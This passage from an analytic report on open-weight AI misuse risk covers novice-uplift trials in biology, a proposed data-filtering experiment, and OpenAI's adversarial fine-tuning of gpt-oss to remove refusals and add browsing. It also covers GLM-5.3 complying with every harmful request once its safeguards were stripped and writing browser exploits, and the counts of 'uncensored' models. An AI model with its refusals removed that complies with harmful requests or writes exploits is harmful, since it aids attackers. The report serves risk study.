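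The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with the models' help, so a novice would often have done better by copying the model's answer. An agent that runs its own searches therefore leaves less for the user to get wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the help models give in written answers carries over to the laboratory work a real project requires. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models whose safety classifiers were off. The novices spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on laboratory tasks. They were given no written procedures and were trained only in safety and in using language models. Of those with models, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

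With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if the models had doubled the number who finished, to ten against five, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The group with models did have a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but its 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and substantial help.

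The chat records help explain the modest result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the models, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques that are hard to describe.

Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices much more with written problems than with laboratory work. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the trial's upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to them.

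Neither study measured a tool-augmentation attack on a model that lacked the relevant knowledge. The models had learned a great deal of biology in training, and neither study separated what the models remembered from what they or their users looked up. The studies therefore estimate the formula's p₁ for a model with that knowledge, but how well data filtering protects against an attacker with search depends on p₁ for a model without it.

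### An experiment with an ignorant model and a competent one

Casper and colleagues call for comparing how a model that lacks knowledge of a field and a model competent in it perform on complex real-world tasks when both have access to search. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Researchers could run the experiment on a harmless field such as bell-ringing. They would train two identical models, except that a filter would remove every document about bell-ringing from the data for one of them. Both models would then get the same training in following instructions and using search, with no bell-ringing in it. The experiment would need these conditions:

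| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Novices with search | What people can do with the tool alone |
| Novices with search and the ignorant model | What a model's ability to search, read and reason adds |
| Novices with search and the competent model | What stored knowledge adds to that |
| Each model with search, working alone | Whether the novice helps or gets in the way |
| Each model with documents chosen by an expert | Whether the ignorant model struggles to find the right pages or to use them |

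The tasks should have no ready-made answer online. For example, participants might compose a long sequence of changes that suits a band with two beginners, or work out from a recording why a band broke down and plan its next practice. A short program can check that a composition never repeats a change, and experienced ringers who don't know which group produced the work can grade the rest. The main measure would be the share of tasks completed in a fixed time. Partial credit would also matter, because the laboratory trial showed that researchers learn little when almost nobody finishes. Everyone should search the same saved copy of the web.

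Suppose the novices complete 20% of the tasks with search alone, 32% with the ignorant model and 50% with the competent one. The ignorant model's uplift is then 12 percentage points and the competent model's is 30, so filtering has removed (30 − 12) ÷ 30 = 60% of the uplift, even though the novices can search. If the ignorant model gave no uplift, O'Brien and colleagues' objection would hold for filtered models, and search tools would do little to undermine filtering. If it helped nearly as much as the competent model, filtering would be of little use against anyone with a search engine.

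A better version would remove bell-ringing from one model's training data and beekeeping from the other's. Each model would be competent in the field that the other lacked, so a difference in general ability would largely cancel out. The main obstacle is the cost of training a much more capable pair from scratch, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were too weak to carry out long research tasks.

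### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried something close to a combined attack on it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

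The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web. They compared the resulting model with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

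The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests at least one other came close. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

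Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. In cybersecurity, browsing made little difference. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. It usually failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Search seems to help most when a model lacks facts, and much less when it can't carry out a long piece of work.

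The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the others and gave most of them no tools. The study may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. It doesn't show how a model that lacked the relevant knowledge would perform, since OpenAI had only halved several of the biology datasets. It also measured the model's test scores, not what people could do with its help, so it doesn't resolve the uplift objection.

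The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company gave particular weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already available. But small increases can add up. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last, ten releases add 30 points, though no single release looks like a big step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

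The study found that a tampered open model fell short of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in biology, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat. That finding is no longer reassuring, because the best open-weight models of late 2026 match closed models released more than a year after o3.

### Tests of later open models

In March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Since then, no developer appears to have published a pre-release test that combines tampering and search.

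*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Anthropic's September tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released by Z.ai. The model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Because these were different tests, they don't show how much more a person could achieve with the altered model.

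An October report on the same model, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, bears more directly on the uplift objection. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Far fewer people could have worked out an attack from the fixes than could have read them, so the model's contribution was to apply public information. This is easier to demonstrate in cybersecurity, where the whole task takes place on a computer, than in biology.

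### The gap between open and closed models

An open-weight model also adds less if a hosted model would give the attacker the same help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Stricter filters on hosted models make an unmonitored alternative more valuable, if it is good enough.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's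 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. One possible reason is that public questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its score.

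For an attacker, the gap is roughly the time between a capability appearing on a monitored service and becoming available without monitoring. On these figures, it ranges from about two months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to about ten. But none of the measures covers hazardous biology or tests how well a model researches an unfamiliar subject, and the gap could be wider or narrower in those areas.

### What a count of modified models leaves out

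Many open-weight models are already available with their refusals removed. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. Some uploaders advertise their models for cyberattacks, and Hugging Face has taken down at least one of these and left others up.

The count includes different versions of the same model. Several of Stokel-Walker's examples are alterations of GLM-5.3, and someone who has one of them may gain nothing from the rest. A tag also doesn't show how thoroughly a model's refusals have been removed. One uploader reports that an altered model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, and one of the "uncensored" models that Yu and colleagues tested refused 79% of a set of unsafe questions.

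The tags also don't show why people want these models. The developer of one popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine". Some users may want help with violent fiction or be tired of a model that refuses harmless medical questions. But the count also excludes people who remove a model's refusals and never upload the result.

The evidence of misuse in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can observe most use of these models. Several people said online that they had used altered models to make pornography, and someone in an extremist chat room claimed to have used one to research a bombing. That claim may be false, and even if true, it doesn't show that the model gave the person anything a search engine would not have.

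The evidence is better when the harmful product circulates. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find and examine those images, but a model's help with a private research project may leave no comparable evidence.

In the formula, a large supply of altered models might raise A₁ by making it easier to try. But p₁, p₀ and H can't be estimated from the count, so the same 6,500 models could add a great deal of harm or very little. Investigators of real cases could collect more useful evidence by recording which model a person used, whether it could search, and what it supplied that the person had not already found.
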